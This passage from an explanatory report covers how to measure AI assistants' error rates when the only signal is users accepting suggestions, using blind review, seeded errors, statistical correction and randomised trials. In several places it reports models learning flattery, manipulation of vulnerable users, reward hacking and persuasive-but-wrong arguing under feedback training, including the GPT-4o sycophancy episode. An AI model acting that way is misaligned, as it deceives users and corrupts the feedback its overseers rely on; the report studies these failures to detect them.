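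In a reply included in the same account, the original researchers say that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the text from the model that assigned rewards to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned this and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

The two sets of results have compatible implications for training on acceptances. Someone who can't see the text will accept right and wrong answers about equally often, so a model can get more approval only by arguing better. If she can check the text, she will accept correct answers more often, and training improves accuracy. Many operators are closer to the person who can't see the text, for example when they approve a script they haven't opened. The effect sizes in the original experiment are a poor guide to real products,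 though, because a commercial coding assistant usually has the information it needs to be right.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

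OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. A thumbs-up also differs slightly from an acceptance, because it means the user liked an answer, not necessarily that she acted on it.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly on ratings, and its A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. If users rate flattery highly, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

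*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, reports similar trouble with models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to useful questions the chatbot asked, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward had the opposite problem of encouraging too many clarifying questions. The developers of the chatbots concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

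User ratings can still be useful. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier system, by Han and colleagues, that rewarded a model for the positive reactions it was likely to get. The system brought gains in live use, but the reward encouraged reward hacking, so the developers had to balance it against helpfulness and safety.

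The harm can also fall on a few people without affecting the average. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of 50 conversations would see only one vulnerable user on average. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, but the result shows that good average behaviour is weak evidence that a model treats every user well.

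### Can retraining correct itself?

All of this makes training on a model's own influence sound like a process that gets steadily worse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that it often doesn't. He assumes that each outcome has one part that doesn't depend on the model and another that does. In his main example, the average outcome for a case x is:

α·f*(x) + β·h(x)

Here h(x) is the current model's prediction, f*(x) is the *stable signal*, and α and β are the strengths of their influence on the outcome. For a video site, the outcome might be how long people watch a video. The stable signal would be the video's quality. The model's prediction also affects the outcome because the site displays videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is high.

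A model retrained on these outcomes learns the whole sum, which becomes the new h. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining makes h converge to α/(1 − β) times the stable signal from any starting point. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the model has nine times as much influence as quality does, but its predictions still end up matching quality. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so about 22 rounds remove nine-tenths of it.

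If β is 1 or more, the predictions can grow without limit. Hardt shows that the developer can prevent this by penalising large predictions (*regularisation*) or by rescaling them after each round (*normalisation*). The model then converges on the direction of the stable signal, so it ranks cases in the same order as the stable signal, but its predictions may be too high or too low.

This is a serious objection to the idea that feedback loops must end in collapse, and the hospital example supports it. We can rewrite the formula for the false-positive rate as f′ = 0.05 + 0.57f, which has the same form as Hardt's, with a feedback strength of 0.57. The rate does stop changing, but it settles at 11.6%, compared with 5% for a program trained on clean labels.

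Accepted labels can meet Hardt's conditions only if they contain a stable signal. If operators confirm everything, the labels repeat the model's predictions and retraining has nothing else to learn from. If operators sometimes decide for themselves, the stable signal is what they would have concluded without the model, including their mistakes and their preference for answers that look right. At best, retraining would produce a model that ranks cases as unaided operators would. This could be good enough for reading a clear X-ray, but not for finding bugs that programmers routinely miss.

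Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences all cases equally. Suppose that unaided judgement contributes 0.3 to the score of one scan and 0.2 to the score of another, so the first should rank higher. If radiologists give the program's score a weight of 0.2 on the first scan and 0.6 on the second, the scores settle at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which reverses the order. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences in weight and confirms that the result may no longer match the stable signal. The mammography and labelling experiments suggest that these differences are common, since people follow some kinds of wrong suggestion far more often than others.

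A correct ranking may also not be enough, because a program that flags patients needs a threshold, and a hospital needs to know how many healthy people will score above it. In the intensive-care simulation, the simple model's ranking stayed about as good as before while its false-positive rate kept rising.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. A fixed share of new, real data in every round is enough to bring the model back to the real distribution. If that share is 10% and the developer discards the old data each time, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round, as in the video example. If the developer keeps everything and adds the same mixture each time, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results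 assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a real model would do worse.

Accepted suggestions don't count as new, real data in this sense, because the model wrote them and operators only chose which to keep. Labels that reliable people make without seeing a suggestion do count. A model that keeps training on acceptances could therefore still converge on something close to the truth, but only if its developer keeps paying for some labels made without the assistant.

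## Checking assistants against independently established outcomes

An outcome is independent of an assistant if whoever judged the case did not see the assistant's suggestion, nobody chose the case based on whether an operator accepted that suggestion, and the assistant did not change the outcome itself.

A second radiologist who reads a mammogram without the program's suggestion meets the first condition. But if the hospital sends her only the images on which the program and the first radiologist disagreed, she will never see an error by the program that the first radiologist accepted. The third condition matters most for predictions, because doctors who act on a correct warning may prevent the outcome it predicted.

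An independent outcome can still be wrong, since people and machines sometimes make the same mistakes, but the suggestion won't have caused the agreement.

### Blind review of a random sample

The most direct check starts with a random sample of the assistant's suggestions, both accepted and rejected. A reviewer answers each original question without seeing the suggestion or the operator's decision. If her answer differs from the suggestion, another person decides between the two without knowing which came from the assistant.

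The assistant in the earlier example has an error rate of 10%. Its operators accept 95% of its correct suggestions and 70% of its wrong ones, so its accept rate is 92.5%. In a random sample of 400 suggestions, reviewers would find about 40 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 10%, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log, so 400 reviews work as well for 50 million suggestions as for 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

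Reviewing only the rejections, because someone has already objected to them, misses the errors that operators accept. In every 1,000 suggestions from this assistant, operators reject 75, of which 30 are wrong. They also accept 70 wrong suggestions, so a review of rejections would put the error rate at 3% instead of 10%. Such a review can also reverse a comparison between assistants. Suppose operators reject 70 of Assistant 1's 100 errors and 40 of Assistant 2's 200. Assistant 2 would seem to make fewer errors, though it makes twice as many.

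Ordinary code review cannot replace checking a random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. The reviewers could also see the proposed code, so they were not blind to it.

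At ten minutes each, 400 blind reviews take 67 hours of expert time. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the wrong-acceptance rate b, because 40 errors leave a margin of about 14 points either way.

Reviewers' own mistakes tend to inflate the error rate when most suggestions are correct. If a reviewer catches all 40 errors in 400 suggestions but also disputes 5% of the 360 correct ones, she reports 58 errors, a rate of 14.5% instead of the true 10%. The third person is meant to remove these false errors, but can't catch errors that the reviewer and the assistant share, because nobody refers those cases.

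*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiological societies, recommends testing a model's accuracy on the intended patients before introducing it, then monitoring it for drift. A hospital could monitor drift with a small blind sample every month, starting before radiologists see any of the model's suggestions.

### Recording a judgement first

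An operator can supply an independent answer by recording it before she sees the AI's suggestion. The software has to lock that first answer and store it with the suggestion and her final decision. Even if she then follows the AI's errors, as Pesapane's radiologists often did, her employer can still score the AI against her first answer.

Asking operators for an answer before they see the assistant's output roughly doubles the number of decisions, and an operator who knows that help is coming may give a hasty first answer. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for first answers in a random 5% of cases.

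For written work, clinicians can write whole reference answers without AI. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used this method at Dartmouth to test AI-drafted replies to patients. For one test set, four paid clinicians replied to 300 real messages without the usual time pressure. For another, three clinicians answered 100 partly synthetic messages. A language model then matched each sentence of a clinician's reply to the AI's draft to estimate how much the clinician would have to add and delete.

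On the partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model had an F1 score of 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. Clinicians' replies matched each other about as poorly, scoring 0.24 when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Most of the mismatch between an AI draft and a reference reply may therefore reflect differences in how clinicians write, and is weak evidence that the draft is wrong.

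Comparing what the replies covered was more revealing. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

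A clinician who starts from a fluent draft could easily overlook a missing question, just as Levy's annotators overlooked concepts that the software had not marked. The same weakness affects studies in which clinicians rate drafts directly. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two hospital-run models to those from Epic, a maker of health record software. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Ratings are quicker to collect and allow for several good answers, but if every draft leaves out the same question, the rater has no cue in the text that it is missing.

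### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a wrong suggestion that testers insert deliberately to see whether the operator catches it. Airport baggage software similarly inserts images of weapons, then tells the screener that it was a test. An assistant could occasionally replace a real suggestion with a wrong one, log the operator's response and withdraw the suggestion before it did any harm. Anthropic tested permission prompts similarly. To test for omission errors, testers hide a correct mark instead of adding a false one.

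Testers should seed both misses and false alarms, because results from one may not carry over to the other. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, gave people in a simulated baggage-screening task an aid that was prone to one or the other. They found no general difference in how much the two kinds of error affected accuracy. In the clinical experiments, by contrast, specialists resisted false marks but did much worse when marks were missing.

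Seeding errors frequently changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If b is near 70%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 320 seeded errors. At one seeded error per 200 suggestions, the test needs about 64,000 suggestions. At one per 20, it needs a tenth as many, but if only 1% of real suggestions are wrong, operators will meet about six times as many errors as normal. The prevalence effect would then make them more watchful than usual, and the measured b would be too low.

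Seeds that are too easy also lower b. The emissions experiment would have measured b at 18% if it had used only confused digits, and at 69% if it had used only values that broke a definition. The most realistic seeds are probably errors that the assistant made and operators accepted, which blind review can find. Even these leave out errors that no reviewer has noticed.

In a hospital, the safest approach is to use old cases with known outcomes, so that no seeded error can reach a patient. Operators should know that tests take place, but not when. The company also has to exclude the seeded cases from its accept rate and training data.

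### Working back from clicks to errors

With estimates of a and b, a company can solve the accept-rate formula for the error rate:

e = (a − A)/(a − b)

For A = 92.5%, a = 95% and b = 70%, this is 2.5 divided by 25, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the same calculation in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since then to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The accuracy of the estimated error rate depends on how accurately the company has measured a and b. If operators accepted 35 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% interval for b is roughly 57% to 83%. That range puts the error rate between about 7% and 21%, even if the company knows a exactly.

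The estimated error rate depends more on a, the share of correct suggestions that operators accept, than on the share of errors they accept, and a won't be known exactly. Lowering a by one point, to 94%, changes the estimated error rate to 6%, and raising it by one point changes the estimate to 13%. If a were measured at 92%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring a to within one point requires about 1,800 suggestions known to be correct, which seeded errors can't provide. The estimate will also be too low if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. If operators accept 50% of the seeded errors but 70% of real errors, the formula gives an error rate of 5.6%, little more than half the true figure.

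Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have the same problem, with the AI judge in place of the operator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and a way to divide the labelled examples between correct and wrong answers that makes the interval as narrow as possible. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when the correction fails. The variance grows with the inverse square of the gap a − b, so halving the gap roughly doubles the margin of error.

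Fiedler also warns against measuring a and b on one model and reusing them for another. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge had a gap of 38 points when it graded one model's answers and 9 points when it graded another's. In that subject, applying a single correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. For example, combining hypothetical Assistant 1's rates (a = 90%, b = 30%) with Assistant 2's accept rate of 88% gives Assistant 2 an estimated error rate of about 3%, when its true rate is 20%.

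### Correcting a large log with a small audit

A company with a random blind sample doesn't need to solve for e, because the sample already gives the error rate. It may still want to use the millions of clicks in its log. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small set of trusted answers with easily obtained predictions for every case.

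If the company treats each rejection as a prediction that the suggestion was wrong, its uncorrected estimate of the error rate is 7.5%, the share of all logged suggestions that operators rejected. Of the 400 audited suggestions, operators had rejected 34 (8.5%), while blind reviewers found errors in 42 (10.5%). Rejections therefore understated the error rate by 2 percentage points in the audit, and adding those 2 points to 7.5% gives a corrected estimate of 9.5%.

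The estimate is lower than the audit's own 10.5% because the audit happened to include more rejections than usual, and so perhaps more errors. If the audited suggestions are a random sample, the correction removes the bias however poor the predictions are. But poor predictions can make the result less precise than the audit alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions by how informative they are. For these operators, 40% of rejected suggestions are wrong, compared with about 8% of accepted ones, and the best weight is the difference between these rates, about 0.32. The company then lowers the audit's figure only slightly, from 10.5% to 10.2%.

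The table compares the methods when the audit covers 400 suggestions, the log is very large, the error rate is 10% and the right-acceptance rate is 95%.

| Method | Margin if operators accept 70% of errors | Margin if they accept 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the errors in the audit | ±2.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| Estimate a and b from the audit and solve for e | ±9.9 | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±3.3 | ±2.4 |
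| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±2.8 | ±2.1 |

When operators accept most errors, solving for e gives a margin of error more than three times that of a simple count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than solving for e in large samples.

The clicks save few human reviews in the first column. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a rule of thumb from comparing translation systems: the share of human judgements that a cheap signal saves is about the square of its correlation with those judgements. When operators accept 70% of errors, their rejections have a correlation of about 0.28 with actual errors, so using the log saves only 8% of the reviews. When operators accept 15% of errors, the correlation is 0.71 and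 using the log saves half. A company could use other cheap signals in the same way, such as test results or a second model's opinion.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a good example, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

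The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Symptoms usually reveal these cancers, regardless of what the program suggested. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if it did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI passed, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

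Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the known cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that screening with the AI works at least as well as the standard method. However, the trial compared two whole ways of organising screening, and these results don't show how often radiologists confirmed the AI's errors, so they don't measure b.

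The two percentages for cancers caught are also not fully independent of the assistant, because it can add to the known cancers it is scored against by leading to more biopsies that find cancer. Together with the interval rates, the percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, but the known totals were about 420 and 355. The AI group had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

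Measuring later outcomes also takes many patients and a long time. Even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, the main result rests on about 175 interval cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, most Swedish women go 18 months to two years between screenings. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. By then, a hospital might be considering a newer version of the program.

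Outcomes are available sooner in software, where tests take minutes. The tests are independent as long as the assistant didn't write them. An assistant that writes both the code and the tests may make the same mistake in each, such as misunderstanding a tax rule. After release, companies can count defects, failures and *reverts* (changes that undo earlier ones).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used reverts in a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from about 21 pull requests per active developer to 44, and the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-authored.

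The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved about half without commenting, which is close to just clicking "accept". Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

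He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that rapid growth in output dilutes the share of reverts. Developers also revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. With fewer people reading the code, a steady revert rate could mean that faults were no more common, or that they were more common but people noticed a smaller share of them.

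### Random assignment

Researchers can also compare results with and without the assistant, assigning people or tasks to each condition at random. This method doesn't require them to decide which suggestions were wrong, but it shows only whether the assistant helps overall. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run this kind of experiment twice with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026).

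In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and lower pay probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because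 they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

Suppose, for example, that AI saves 60% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, an average saving of 30%. If developers hold back half of the tasks AI helps with, the tasks it helps with make up only a third of those left in the experiment, and the measured saving falls to 20%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it estimated, but can't say by how much. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

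METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more of the AI enthusiasts might refuse to take part. None of these changes would show whether the finished code was correct. To check that, reviewers would have to grade work from both conditions without knowing which work was done with AI.

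Companies can use a small version of this design every day by hiding the assistant's suggestion in a random 2% of cases. Out of 50,000 cases a month, that would produce 1,000 answers that the assistant did not influence, and operators could not choose which cases were included. In medicine, the objection is that patients in those cases lose whatever benefit the assistant brings.

### When nothing can settle the answer

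Some suggestions can't be checked against an independent outcome. Nobody can know whether a patient would have died without the treatment that a warning prompted, and people who sort interview excerpts into themes may disagree without either side being wrong. In these cases researchers can still collect judgements from several people who haven't seen the suggestion, then check whether the assistant differs from them more than they differ from each other, as the Dartmouth comparison did. If the assistant passes this check, its answers are typical of an expert's but not necessarily correct.

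When a task has no single right answer, evaluators can often still check part of the response. For example, there are many reasonable ways to reply to a worried patient, but a pharmacist can check whether the dose in a reply is safe. For the parts that can't be checked, evaluators should report the accept rate as a measure of what people accepted and leave the error rate blank.

### Recording where each label came from

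All of these checks depend on records that many systems don't keep. For each label, the software should store the suggestion, the version of the assistant that made it, whether and when the operator saw it, and any answer the operator gave beforehand. Later users can then tell which labels operators made after seeing a suggestion.

A note that AI was involved is better than nothing, but it leaves a lot out. The company that He and colleagues studied labelled some pull requests as created by AI, but the researchers could not observe how it chose which ones to label. AI can also influence a judgment indirectly. A radiologist may read this year's mammogram without an AI suggestion but consult last year's report, in which a colleague followed one.

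Developers should permanently reserve some of the uninfluenced cases for testing. A model that has trained on a case may remember the answer, so its score on that case is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Training on other images from the same patient, or on near-copies of the same code, causes the same problem. But training also needs uninfluenced labels, because they pull a retrained model back towards the truth. If hiding suggestions yields 1,000 such labels a month, a developer might train on 700 and reserve 300. Choosing the 300 at random keeps the test representative, and adding new ones each month keeps it current.

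### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both automation bias and feedback loops, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date probably applies to most radiology software. Ordinary coding assistants are probably not high-risk under the Act.

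The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out a provider's duty to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, known as automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support this objection, since teaching Skitka's students about these errors only partly protected them. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many wrong outputs overseers may accept, so a hospital could make its radiologists fully aware of automation bias without measuring b.

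Article 15 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This clearly covers a program that updates itself from radiologists' confirmations. It is less clear whether it covers one that the developer retrains once a year on the same confirmations and releases as a new version, even though this creates the same loop.
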